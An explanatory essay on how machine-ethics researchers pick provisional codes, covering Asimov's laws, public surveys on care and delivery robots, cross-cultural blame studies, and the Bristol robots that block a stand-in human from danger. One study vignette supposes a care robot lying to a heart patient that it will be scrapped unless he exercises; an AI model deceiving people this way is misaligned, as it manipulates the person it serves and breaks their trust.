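# Testing Robot Ethics Without an Agreed Code: How Researchers Choose the Rules

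## What a robot code of ethics is, and why a test needs one

A robot's code of ethics is a set of rules for deciding which actions the robot may take, which it must take, and which are better than others. A rule can be as narrow as "obey posted speed limits" or as broad as "never cause harm to a human being", both examples from Allen, Wallach and Smit's *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006). Computer scientists and philosophers have been writing such rules into software, and sometimes into working robots, since the 1990s, but none of their codes has been generally accepted.

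Anyone who wants to show that a robot can act on ethical rules therefore has to pick some. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues faced this problem in a very simple setting in their 2019 paper, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They used one robot, a second robot standing in for a person, and a few objects that the experimenters could declare safe or dangerous. They wrote that there was no agreement on the code that a robot should adhere to, "even in simple scenarios". They still needed rules to judge the robot's behaviour against, so they used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 science-fiction story, "without assigning any particular status to these laws". A provisional code is one that researchers adopt in this way, to have something to check behaviour against, without claiming that its rules are right.

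Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless obeying would break the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other two. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are simple and famous, and because Asimov wrote them for robots, whereas a traditional ethical theory would need adapting. They acknowledged faults in the laws, including that they give a robot no way to choose when two people are in danger and it can save only one. The philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, pointed out that a robot that took the first law literally might have to go out into the world to prevent harm to strangers, or interfere with any human plan that carried some risk. Nallur (2020), in his survey *Landscape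 of Machine Implemented Ethics*, reported general acceptance that the laws are unsuitable for real use. This is something of an advantage in a provisional code, since few readers will mistake the choice for an endorsement.

### How much disagreement there is

Bremner and colleagues cite a single source for the lack of agreement, a 2007 article by a computer scientist and a philosopher, and it supports about half of the claim. The two do write that even experts have not completely codified ethics, and that machines may for now have to manage without principles that would resolve every dispute. But they also see a consensus emerging in biomedical ethics, where people have had to argue over real cases and where the goal, the patient's best possible health, is easy to defend. They think hard questions such as abortion need more time, and deny that all answers to them are equally good. Their own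 program learns only from cases on which ethicists already agree, so they clearly believed such cases existed. None of this supports the words "even in simple scenarios". If anything, the article suggests looking for agreement in simple scenarios, and an article from 2007 could not in any case show how much agreement there was in 2019.

Two surveys of the field provided better evidence a year later. Nallur found no consensus on which ethics to put into machines, how to do it, or how to tell whether it had worked. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviewed 49 papers describing 48 systems and found no benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with reference answers) and no consensus on what the correct output would be. Allen and colleagues had given the underlying reason in 2006. A good chess program wins games, and a good robotic vacuum cleaner cleans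 floors without much supervision, but nobody has a comparable specification for good moral behaviour. An engineer therefore has nowhere to look up whether a household robot should rush to help a stranger if that delays an errand for its owner, or whether the owner should be able to set this in advance.

Tolmeijer and colleagues nonetheless warn against overstating this. Extremely difficult ethical decisions are rare in ordinary life, and in many domains laypeople and experts broadly agree on what counts as adequate behaviour. They suggest using machines only in such everyday settings.

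This is compatible with the 2019 claim, because people can agree on what to do in an ordinary case without agreeing on a code. Almost everyone would want the robot to step in front of someone who is about to walk into a hazard unawares. But a code also has to cover the person who knows about the hazard and wants to go on anyway, and it has to specify how close is too close. Bremner and colleagues avoided the question of the knowing risk-taker by having their robot always assume that the human doesn't know which objects are dangerous. In a footnote, they define ethical values as "generally agreed right actions" that maintain such things as safety and dignity, so they take some agreement on values for granted. They still lack an agreed set of rules that would turn those values into a decision every time.

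### Machine ethics and its vocabulary

Machine ethics, the field that works on this problem, tries to make machines take ethical considerations into account in their own decisions, whereas the older field of computer ethics deals with what people do with their computers. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the objection that weak versions of machine ethics use "having an ethics" to mean less than anyone would normally accept, for instance by leaving out reflection, while strong versions describe moral agents that may not currently exist. This is a serious objection to grand claims about moral machines, but it matters little for an experiment like the one of 2019, which only requires a program to consult some rules before the robot moves.

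Moor's four kinds of ethical agent help separate modest claims about robot ethics from ambitious ones. An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar, for example, reduced the demand for enslaved boys as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design, as when a cash machine checks that the customer has the funds. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical rules and uses them to reason about its situation. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, intentions and free will. Bremner and colleagues aim to build an explicit ethical agent and state that they are not claiming a full one. Their code of ethics is in an ethical layer, a separate part of the control software that checks the actions the rest of the system proposes and can replace them.

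Researchers must also choose how to put the rules into the machine. In a top-down approach, people settle the rules first and programmers translate them into code. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, so nobody has to write the rules down. Most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed are top-down, and a little under a quarter combine the two approaches. Bremner and colleagues chose a top-down approach because people can read explicit rules and a program can check them. In a bottom-up approach, someone still has to label the examples, and that person makes much of the choice of ethical code.

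The rules mostly come from two families of ethical theory. Consequentialism judges an action by its outcomes. Tolmeijer and colleagues give the example of a woman on the subway who helps an elderly man while teenagers harass him. A consequentialist would say she acts well because the pain and humiliation she spares him outweigh the teenagers' amusement. A consequentialist robot has to predict the results of each available action and score them, and much of the difficulty is in the scoring. Programmers can count deaths in a trolley problem, where a runaway tram will kill one group of people or another, but well-being in a care home is much harder to quantify.

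Deontology judges an action by duties, rights or intentions, either alongside outcomes or instead of them. The woman on the subway does right because there is a duty to help people in distress. Because intentions can matter a good deal, a follower of Kant would say that a man who tries to send someone the wrong way acts wrongly even if he is misinformed and tells the truth by accident. Robots have no intentions in any obvious sense, so Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* concludes that consequentialist robots are much easier to build. Yet Tolmeijer and colleagues classed 15 systems as deontological and only 9 as consequentialist, presumably because a list of duties is easy to program if intentions are ignored. The distinction is also unclear. Asimov's laws read like duties, but Nallur counts them as consequentialist, which makes sense for a robot that applies them by predicting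 who will come to harm.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A thermostat is good if it turns the heating on when the temperature falls below the set point. Testing an ethical machine also means comparing what it did with what it should have done, so the test needs a standard. A mathematical proof needs one too. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that proving a system behaves correctly presupposes a correct specification that people widely accept. Allen and colleagues discuss a test with no written rules, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, and the machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance would allow. This test still relies on a standard, ordinary human conduct, which they concede may be too low. More than half of the authors in the 2020 survey offered no evaluation of their system or only an informal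 one, such as a few worked examples, perhaps because standards are so hard to find.

With a provisional code in place, researchers can test whether the robot follows its rules. This is called verification, which means showing that a system does what its specification says. The result can be sound even if the rules are bad. Bremner and colleagues produced a proof by model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a model of the system. The answer isn't obvious even when nobody disputes the rules. According to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), developers already write ethical principles into the configuration files that instruct AI agents in software work, and nobody knows whether the agents follow them.

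*Validation* means showing that the rules are right for the people concerned, though roboticists often use the word more loosely for any trial on real hardware. A robot can pass every test of whether it obeys its rules and still fail validation, as a robot that perfectly followed Asimov's laws presumably would. Suppose a configuration file confines an agent to one directory, and the agent comes across a password that someone has left in a file outside it. An agent that ignores the password has followed its rule, but validation would also require showing that the rule was a good one to follow at that moment.

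The usual vocabulary makes it easy to confuse obeying a code with acting rightly. Bremner and colleagues write that their robot makes "demonstrably correct ethical decisions", where "correct" can only mean correct by Asimov's laws. Tolmeijer and colleagues, in their table of evaluation methods, list an earlier robot that ran on Asimov's laws as tested against "laws", the same heading they use for systems tested against actual legislation.

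Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three candidates for deciding whether the rules are right, and find fault with each. The general public disagrees across cultures and within them, and broad agreement proves little, since large parts of the world once agreed that slavery was acceptable. Experts in ethics are sometimes deeply divided too, and some critics question whether they have any special expertise. The law doesn't cover most everyday morality; lying, for example, is usually legal.

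Having the right answer also does not give anyone the authority to impose it. In Moor's example, a robot may be perfectly competent to judge what a woman should eat at her next meal, but she may still justifiably want to choose for herself. Some designers respond by giving users the choice. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes a robot that takes an ethical profile from each user without committing that user to a single theory. Its designers admit that their own beliefs may influence which dispositions a profile can contain. The formula that weighs the options is also inspired by utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, so users do not choose all of the robot's ethics.

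All three questions concern rules that a robot computes with. The terms "robot ethics" and "principles of robotics" are often also used for rules addressed to the people who design, sell and use the machines. The 2019 paper contains both kinds. The robot's software uses Asimov's laws to determine which way the robot walks. The paper also requires engineers to make ethical reasoning transparent, verifiable and able to take the initiative, but the robot never consults these requirements. An observer can test the first law by watching the robot or analysing its program, but to find out whether engineers have met the requirement for transparency, the observer has to ask what they recorded and who is allowed to see it.

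Developers sometimes base a machine's rules on ethical principles written for people. Nallur describes a medical program whose developers started from the principles of biomedical ethics, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had set out for human practitioners. The program advised a nurse on whether to try again when a patient refused treatment, and the nurse was free to ignore the advice.

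## The lift, the drink and the remote control: disagreement in everyday situations

An office delivery robot taking a package upstairs reaches the lift, where a person is already waiting. For safety reasons the robot can't ride with anyone else, so one of them has to let the other go first. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank that gathers views on robots from users, industry, policymakers and academics, surveyed people about this situation and then programmed a robot with their answers. AJung Moon, one of its founders, described the project in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014).

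### Who should get the lift

The survey had twelve versions. The person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, and was either waiting for the lift or already inside it. The robot's mail was either urgent or not. For each version, respondents ranked four things the robot could do:

- give way, and say that it will take the next lift
- stand by the lift and do nothing
- say that it has urgent mail, ask the person to get out, and take the lift
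- say that its errand is urgent, and ask whether the person is in a hurry

Eight people answered. When the mail was urgent, they thought it most appropriate for the robot to ask whether the person was in a hurry and least appropriate for it to do nothing. When the mail could wait, they ranked giving way first and refusing to give way last. The top and bottom answers did not change if the person was in a wheelchair, carrying a heavy load or already inside the lift. Moon doesn't report how the votes split, so all eight may have agreed on each version, or only a bare majority.

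The team then used the rankings to train a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage. A learning program tried out behaviours in each version, with the largest reward for the respondents' favourite and the largest penalty for their least favourite, until it chose the favourite every time. The finished robot works out which of the twelve versions is closest to its situation and does what respondents favoured in that version. The Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* says the group managed to put the moral and social norms of "the stakeholders" into the design. That term is too broad for eight respondents, though Moon does call the survey a pilot.

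Surveying more people would not have completed the code. Asking whether the person is in a hurry only postpones the decision, because the person may say yes, and none of the four options covers what the robot should do then. A programmer would have to decide whether an urgent package matters more than the person being late for a meeting, and whether the robot should take the person's word for it. Moon concludes that the answer may be robots that can negotiate, more than principles that fix their decisions in advance. This is sensible for a lift, where both parties are present and little is at stake. But a robot that negotiates still needs limits on how much it may concede, and whoever is waiting upstairs for the package has no part in the conversation.

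### A drink against doctor's orders

*Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) describes the initiative's later poll on a harder question, which received 325 responses. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, has a care robot at home because she is too unwell to cook or fetch things for herself. She tells it to bring her a drink, although her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. In a parallel case, Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, has lost the use of his right side after a stroke and orders junk food against his doctor's advice. Respondents said whether the robot should obey never, sometimes, often or always, once assuming that the patient owned the robot and once assuming that someone else did, such as a hospital or a relative.

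More than three quarters of respondents thought a patient's own robot should obey at least some of the time, but fewer than half thought so when someone else owned the robot. Those who answered "never" for the patient's own robot gave the same answer when someone else owned it, so more than a quarter of all respondents must have switched to "never" only because the owner had changed. Almost half of those who had said "always" switched to "never".

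The pollsters also asked directly whether the owner should make any difference, and respondents split evenly. This is broadly consistent with the earlier answers, though the initiative presents the two results as being in some tension. If half of the respondents think ownership matters, a large minority should change their answers when the owner changes, as they did. Respondents disagree about whether it matters morally who bought the robot, and more facts about Emma's health would not settle that.

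Respondents also left hundreds of comments. Some wrote that people may do as they please with their own property, while others wrote that the patient's health comes before everything. A third group wanted a compromise, and one of them suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. An engineer could program that, but would have to choose the number of refusals, and the comments give no reason to choose two rather than five. Another respondent wanted the robot to "be wrong once in a while", as humans are. The initiative's members, most of whom have technical backgrounds, admitted that this comment put them "right back to square one", since they had always assumed the aim was to build robots that do the right thing.

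### Fairness, harm and whose wishes prevail

People can agree on which considerations matter and still disagree about what a word such as "fair" means. *Robot Be Good* (2010), by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes an imagined quarrel in the dayroom of an assisted-living home. One resident asks the robot for the remote control so that she can watch *The View*, but another wants to watch *The Price Is Right*. The robot gives the remote to the second resident and tells the first that this is fair because she watched her favourite show the day before.

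The Andersons had not built this robot. The one they had built decided only when to remind a patient about medicine and when to notify an overseer. But the example shows that a word such as "fair" can mean different things to different people. The robot's explanation will satisfy a resident who thinks fairness means taking turns by the day, but not one who asked first, who points out that four other people in the room want her programme, or who slept through most of yesterday's show. All of them want the robot to be fair. In the Andersons' design, people give a learning program ratings of the possible actions, including "a measure of fairness", and the program works out a general principle from them. Someone therefore has to choose among these meanings before the program learns anything.

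The word "harm" is just as open to interpretation, and it matters more because so many proposed codes depend on it. In one story from a laboratory study by Wächter and Lindner (2018), *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, a robot does the shopping for an elderly woman and always puts her change in a donation box for an orphanage. The shopping costs 27 euros and the robot pays with 30, but the cashier hands back 13 euros instead of 3. The robot knows that the cashier will have to make up the difference. Asimov's first law doesn't specify which kinds of harm count. If harm means physical injury, the law has no bearing on the extra ten euros. If it includes losing money, the robot has to give them back. If it also includes going without something one needs, the robot could harm the orphans by returning the money.

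Wächter and Lindner used another story in which people can agree on what the words mean but disagree about how much each consideration matters. A robot called Jonas is supposed to get Mr Smith, who has a weak heart, to exercise and eat better, but nothing has worked. Jonas considers telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. Mr Smith will do his exercises if he believes this. Most people would agree that his health and his trust both matter, but they can still disagree about whether improving his health justifies a lie, and how large the improvement would have to be.

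Thirty students heard these stories from Immanuel, a robotic head that presented them as the experiences of its colleagues. An experimenter sitting behind the students chose its lines. Before learning what the robot in each story had done, the students said what they wanted it to do. Afterwards they rated how much blame it deserved on an eleven-point scale. Across the stories, they gave the most blame to robots that made the utilitarian choice, the one with the best total outcome, and this was clearest in the everyday cases. Wächter and Lindner suggest that companion robots should follow rules or values instead of calculating outcomes. Only thirty students took part, and only some of them heard each ending, so the finding should be tested in a larger study before anyone uses it to choose a theory.

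A designer can't easily rely on ethical theory to do the weighing either. The Andersons point out that a machine could compute what utilitarianism recommends by adding up pleasure and subtracting displeasure for everyone affected. But they write that most ethicists doubt the theory captures everything that matters. For example, it has trouble with justice and can require sacrificing one person for the majority. Asking experts therefore tends to shift the disagreement from what the robot should do to which theory it should follow. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) describes surveys of ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that sorts pills with an older person or plays a game with a child. The adults gave their own ethical choices, while the experts applied several formal ethical frameworks to the same scenes. The experts' answers show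 what each framework recommends, but leave open which framework a robot should have.

In a shared home, people may also dispute whose wishes count. In another story from the Freiburg study, a robot looks after a ten-year-old who wants to watch a film rated twelve. All the other children have seen it, but the parent has forbidden it. Many people would side with the parent, and a designer might turn that into a general rule. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes a similar design, JEEVES, from a robot ethics competition. JEEVES acted as an extension of the mother. It would not deliver alcohol while she was out, and it was cautious about bringing anything hazardous to children or animals. Naming one person whose priorities prevail settles many disputes. But an adult guest who wants a beer while the mother is at work gets no say, and the same rule would give odd results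 in Emma's house, where the candidates are Emma, her doctor and whoever paid for the robot. The organisers put the design to an online poll of 172 people, most of them in the United States, so even a favourable result would be weak evidence about households elsewhere.

### Whether people judge robots by human rules

All of this assumes that a robot should do what a decent person would do in its place, but people may not want that. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, made the first direct comparison of moral judgements about humans and robots, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They used a version of the trolley problem in which a repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. Switching the train to a side track would save the four but kill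 one miner working there.

Participants expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought the human was allowed to switch the train, but they blamed a human who switched it more than one who did nothing.

The finding about blame has held up better than the one about what is permissible. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three more studies in which people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but did the reverse for humans. The robot's appearance seems to matter. Wächter and Lindner describe a picture experiment by Malle's group in which participants showed this pattern for a mechanical-looking robot but judged a humanoid one much as they judged a human.

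Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz carried out the most careful replication in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021). They first gave the mine story to Japanese participants and analysed 503 responses. Then they ran a second version in Japan and the United States at the same time. In this version, the agent can stop the train only by opening a chute, which drops coal onto the track but also causes a worker to fall to his death. They also returned to the data from 127 participants in one of the 2015 experiments. The table gives the percentage of participants in each group who thought it permissible to sacrifice the one miner.

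| Participants and story | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| United States, switch (2015 data) | 73.5 | 65.4 |
| Japan, switch | 64.7 | 54.8 |
| United States, chute | 54.8 | 56.8 |
| Japan, chute | 50.6 | 39.7 |

The eight-point gap in the 2015 data could easily be due to chance. The later American sample showed no gap in the robot's favour, and Komatsu and colleagues mention further American replications, then unpublished, in which people applied the same norms to humans and robots. Only the Japanese participants reliably gave the robot more leeway than the human.

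The chute story also provides the best evidence here that answers differ between countries. Taking humans and robots together, 55.7% of the Americans and 44.7% of the Japanese thought it permissible to open the chute. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted a difference of this kind. They reasoned that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which makes sacrificing someone harder to accept, and that this would not apply to a robot. But the samples were not well matched. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 who took part as coursework, while the Americans were paid online workers with an average age of about 37. Age or occupation could therefore explain some of the apparent cultural difference. The mine disaster is also a poor guide to manners at a lift, where local custom probably matters a good deal.

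Participants in the two countries assigned blame in similar ways. They rated it on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible. When the agent opened the chute, humans and robots received almost the same blame, with averages of 41.2 and 42.4. When the agent did not open it, the robot averaged 23.7 and the human 14.3. This gap was too small to be statistically significant in the American sample alone, although earlier American studies had found a larger one. Across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, the average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small by convention.

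In the chute experiment, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the American participants who read about a robot objected that it was not a proper target of moral judgement, for instance because it was only a machine or because its designers were to blame. The researchers left these people out of the analysis of norms and blame, so the averages cover only those who were willing to judge a robot.

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites earlier work by Komatsu that found people judged wrongness no differently for humans and robots, and work by Bigman and Gray that found people were averse to machines making life-and-death moral decisions. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine both acted independently. Participants blamed whichever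 had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants on a rescue in which the agent had to save somebody. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent accident victim than of a robot that saved two people who had caused the accident. This is hard to reconcile with a general wish for robots to save as many lives as possible. The paper notes that the earlier preference for utilitarian robots appeared specifically when the alternative was to do nothing. Perhaps people dislike a robot that stands by. The eight respondents in the lift survey also ranked doing nothing last when the mail was urgent, although nobody asked them about a human courier who did the same.

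Komatsu and colleagues distinguish between norm judgements, which people make in advance about what an agent may or must do, and blame judgements, which people make afterwards and which also depend on the agent's reasons and intentions. Malle's finding about blame is sturdier than his finding about norms, but it is less useful to someone writing a code, because a code consists of norms. If Americans blame a hesitant robot more than a hesitant repairman while holding both to the same norm, a designer may want the robot to explain itself better, but has no clear reason to give it a different rule.

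### How much people agree on plain cases

The Andersons are more hopeful. They argue that machines usually work in limited domains, and that most ethicists, given a particular situation in such a domain, would agree on what is permissible. Where ethicists would disagree, the Andersons think machines should not make autonomous decisions. Tolmeijer and colleagues' remark about broad agreement in many everyday domains is consistent with this view, as are some of the survey results. In all six versions of the lift story with non-urgent mail, the same answers came first and last.

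Published surveys probably also exaggerate disagreement, because researchers choose cases that divide people. The Open Roboethics initiative asked about Emma's drink because her health and her autonomy conflict. Komatsu and colleagues added the chute because pretests suggested that fewer people would favour intervening, and they later said that its near-even split had helped bring out the difference between the two countries. None of these researchers took a random sample of the decisions that a household robot would face in a week, so their figures can't show what share of those decisions people would dispute. The Andersons offer no survey to support their claim about ethicists. The data show that a single request can divide people evenly, but people may still agree on nearly everything a care robot does in a day.

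The responses suggest that disputed cases also arise in ordinary tasks, where a robot might not recognise them and stop. Fetching a drink is one of the simplest tasks a care robot has, but it becomes disputed when the person asking is an alcoholic. For more than a quarter of the respondents, the answer then depended on who owned the robot. A robot that knew only that Emma had asked for a drink could not tell that the request was disputed.

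Even a robot that recognised the dispute could not always stay out of it. The Andersons' advice to leave such decisions to people works when someone is available to decide and nothing is lost by waiting. When the robot had urgent mail to deliver, respondents least liked it to stand by the lift and do nothing. Emma cannot fetch the drink herself, so while the robot waits for instructions she goes without it, as the doctor wants.

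## The Bristol experiments: robots that act on Asimov's laws

The robot in the 2019 paper by Bremner and colleagues came out of a series of experiments that the roboticist Alan Winfield began at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Winfield had once written in an introductory book that robots cannot be ethical. By the time of Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he thought a robot could be "at least minimally ethical" if it could predict the results of its actions and choose the least harmful. He suspected that a robot with only some of Asimov's laws would not satisfy a moral philosopher, but he hoped that people might trust it more.

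### A hole in the floor

Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, traces the idea to an everyday rescue, in which a passer-by stops someone who isn't looking from walking into a hole in the pavement. The passer-by has to be kind, but also has to predict where the other person will be in a few seconds.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a crude version of that ability. They used e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of a hockey puck, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A square 60 centimetres across, which existed only in software, served as a hole. A camera tracking system gave one e-puck, called A after Asimov, the positions of the hole and the other robots. Another e-puck, called H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole and drove straight at it.

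A simulator, which Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine, ran alongside A's ordinary controller. Every half second it took the robots' current positions, tried about 30 places A could move to, and projected the results for A and H ten seconds ahead. All this ran on a laptop connected to the robot by Wi-Fi, because the e-puck's own computer was too weak.

The program then turned each predicted outcome into a number. Winfield and colleagues explain this with a simplified case where 0 means safe, 10 means fatal, and A has four moves. If A stands still or turns left, A is safe but H falls into the hole. If A drives straight on, both fall in. If A turns right, it bumps into H at low speed, which scores 4 for each but keeps H out of the hole. When H is equally safe whatever A does, A takes the action safest for itself. Otherwise, A takes the action least dangerous for H, so here it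 turns right.

Winfield and colleagues observed that this rule matched Asimov's first law "remarkably well". They had already written the rule, so at this stage the law was more a description of it than a specification. In the real runs, they also gave higher scores to places near A's destination and, whenever the simulation showed another robot in danger, to places near that robot. They write that favouring places near the robot in danger was not strictly necessary, but that it made A react much faster.

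When A was alone in the arena, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was there too, A rescued H in every run by driving close enough to trigger H's collision avoidance, which made H swerve away from the hole. The rescue therefore depended on H turning aside when something got in its way, which a person who wanted to cross the arena might not do.

### Two robots to rescue at once

Winfield (2014) recalls in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the team wanted to report more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second stand-in, H2, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole, so that A would detect both dangers at about the same time. In 33 runs, A rescued one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

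A had enough time to rescue one robot even in the runs where it rescued neither. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, turning almost immediately towards the other, and reaching neither in time. The consequence engine started afresh every half second and kept no record of its previous choice, so nothing made A finish a rescue it had begun. The successful runs depended a good deal on chance. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, and if one danger appeared first in the simulation, A often reached that robot before the tie could delay it.

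Winfield and colleagues decided not to add a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should set such a rule. That makes sense for a choice between a child and an adult, but H and H2 were identical robots at equal distances from the hole, and the first law gives no reason to prefer either. A mainly needed to stick to its choice. If it had picked one at random and ignored the other until the first was safe, it would probably have avoided most of the 14 failures without ranking one life above another. A reader of the blog pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, modern robots that face two equal harms choose at random and then keep to their choice.

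The team did not claim that an ethicist would accept A as ethical. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, quoted by Robohub, reached a similarly limited conclusion after reading the paper. She wrote that consequences matter to some extent in any plausible moral theory, so the robot can take into account "one kind of moral consideration". Saying that it chooses the right action all things considered would be a much stronger claim.

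### Turning distance into danger

In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) addressed all three of Asimov's laws. They put two NAOs, small humanoid robots, in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. The blue NAO had an ethical layer. The red NAO stood in for a human and could give the blue one a spoken order at the start of a run. Two small tables, A and B, marked places to walk to, and the experimenters could declare either of them dangerous. Four overhead cameras tracked the robots by reflective beads on their helmets. The red robot walked at up to 3 centimetres a second and the blue one at up to 8, so the blue robot had a good chance of intercepting the red one. Each robot stopped automatically within half a metre of the other.

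About once a second, the ethical layer ran three modules. The generation module listed the places where the robot could go, which were the two tables and, if the human was walking, three evenly spaced points along the human's expected path. The layer predicted this path by assuming that the human was walking straight towards whichever table was closer to the direction of its gaze.

The prediction module calculated where the robot and the human would end up if the robot went to each place on the list. It assumed both walked in straight lines at their estimated speeds and stopped if they came within half a metre of each other. The evaluation module then scored the results. Vanderelst and Winfield also designed a module to explain the robot's choices to an untrained user, but they did not build it for these experiments.

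The robot and the human each received a safety score:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous table, β is 10 and t is 0.25. The score rises with distance and reaches 0.5 at 25 centimetres, the distance set by t, while β controls how sharply it rises around that point. Someone at the table scores 0.08, someone half a metre away scores 0.92, and someone a metre away scores more than 0.99. Vanderelst and Winfield chose β and t arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

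The layer applies Asimov's laws when it combines the two scores. If the human has given no order and has a score above 0.75, which means ending up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger, the total is the robot's score plus the human's. In all other cases, the total is the human's score alone. The robot's own safety therefore counts only when the human is safe and has given no order. If the highest and lowest totals on the layer's list differ by more than 0.2, it sends the robot to the place with the highest total, wherever the robot was going before. Otherwise it does not interfere.

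Suppose table A is dangerous and the human is walking towards it, while the robot is heading for table B, two metres from A. If the robot carries on, the human will reach A and score 0.08. The robot would score 1.00, but its score doesn't count because the human is in danger, so the total is 0.08.

Now suppose the robot can instead stand in the human's path, half a metre from A. The human will stop half a metre short of the robot, one metre from A, and score 1.00. The robot will score 0.92. The human is safe, so both scores count and the total is 1.92. The difference between the two totals is far above 0.2, so the layer sends the robot to block the path. If the robot could stop the human only 30 centimetres from A, the human would score 0.62. That is below 0.75, so the total would be 0.62 however safe the robot was.

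The danger in these runs was even less real than the hole used in 2014. The automatic stop also applied to the tables, so a human whom nobody blocked would have stopped half a metre from A, a distance the formula rates as safe. The prediction module didn't include this stop, so it predicted that the human would walk all the way to A. This hardly matters in a demonstration with pretend danger, but an observer who knew the formula and watched only the arena would have concluded that nobody needed rescuing.

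### One experiment for each priority

Vanderelst and Winfield reasoned that a robot follows Asimov's laws if it protects itself when nothing more important is at stake, and if each law gives way to the ones above it. They ran one experiment for each requirement. They used the same program throughout and changed only where the robots were going, which table was dangerous and whether the human gave an order.

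| Experiment | Dangerous table | What the human does | What the robot does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Stands still, gives no order | Starts for B, then turns to A | Third law when no other law applies |
| 2 | B | Stands still, orders the robot to B | Goes to B | Second law over third |
| 3 | A | Walks to A, gives no order | Blocks the human, then goes to B | First law over third |
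| 4 | A | Walks to A, orders the robot to B | Blocks the human, then goes to B | First law over second |

The robot behaved as the laws require in all four experiments. In the third, it came closer to the dangerous table than the human did, because it could stop the human only by getting in the way. In a variant of the fourth experiment, the human walked to a safe table and ordered the robot to the dangerous one. The robot went straight there, which suggests that it disobeyed in the main version only because the human was at risk.

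The formula explains each result. In the first experiment, the human is safe wherever the robot goes, so the totals differ only in the robot's score, and the safe table's total is about 0.9 higher. In the second experiment, the order removes the robot's score from the total. All the options then have the same total, so the layer lets the robot continue to the dangerous table. The robot goes there because the spoken order set its destination at the start, not because the layer makes it obey.

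In the journal version of the work, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) scored obedience explicitly. An action gained a point if it carried out an order and lost a point if it ignored one, and neither applied if there was no order. In the original version, the 0.2 threshold applied to the difference between the best and worst options, so a tiny lead over the runner-up could redirect the robot. The journal version applied it to the difference between the best and next best options, which stopped the robot from switching between almost equally good options.

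These experiments test whether a robot follows its rules, and they cover very few situations. Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five runs of each experiment, all with the same two tables. The stand-in for the human always walked in a straight line and stopped when the robot stood in front of it. A real person might complain, or wait for the robot to leave and then carry on to table A. The formula also included no penalty for blocking someone, whereas the simplified example of 2014 had at least given a collision a score of 4.

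### Why they used Asimov

Vanderelst and Winfield wanted to build a controller that would enforce a set of ethical rules once people had settled on one, so they did not need to have the right rules themselves. They saw finding those rules as the work of other researchers, such as Michael and Susan Anderson. They chose Asimov's laws because the laws are well known and were written for robots, much the same reasons that Bremner and colleagues gave later. The ranking of the laws also made the experiments easy to design, though they don't give this as a reason. Each exception in the laws describes a conflict that an experimenter can stage and specifies which law takes priority.

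They doubted whether the laws would suit any practical application, and expected working robots to have specialised codes instead. They argued that although it may be hard to say what makes a good person, it should be easier to say what makes a good driver, and that a robot with few movements, few sensors and one job needs only a limited code. The disagreement over Emma's drink casts some doubt on this, since it arose in about as narrow a job as a robot can have.

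In the journal version, Vanderelst and Winfield justify their choice by the lack of any consensus on rules, "even in simple scenarios", a phrase that Bremner and colleagues also used two years later. They cite *Robot Be Good*, in which Anderson and Anderson write that nobody has produced a general set of principles that everyone accepts. But Anderson and Anderson are optimistic about particular cases, which suggests that consensus is possible in simple scenarios.

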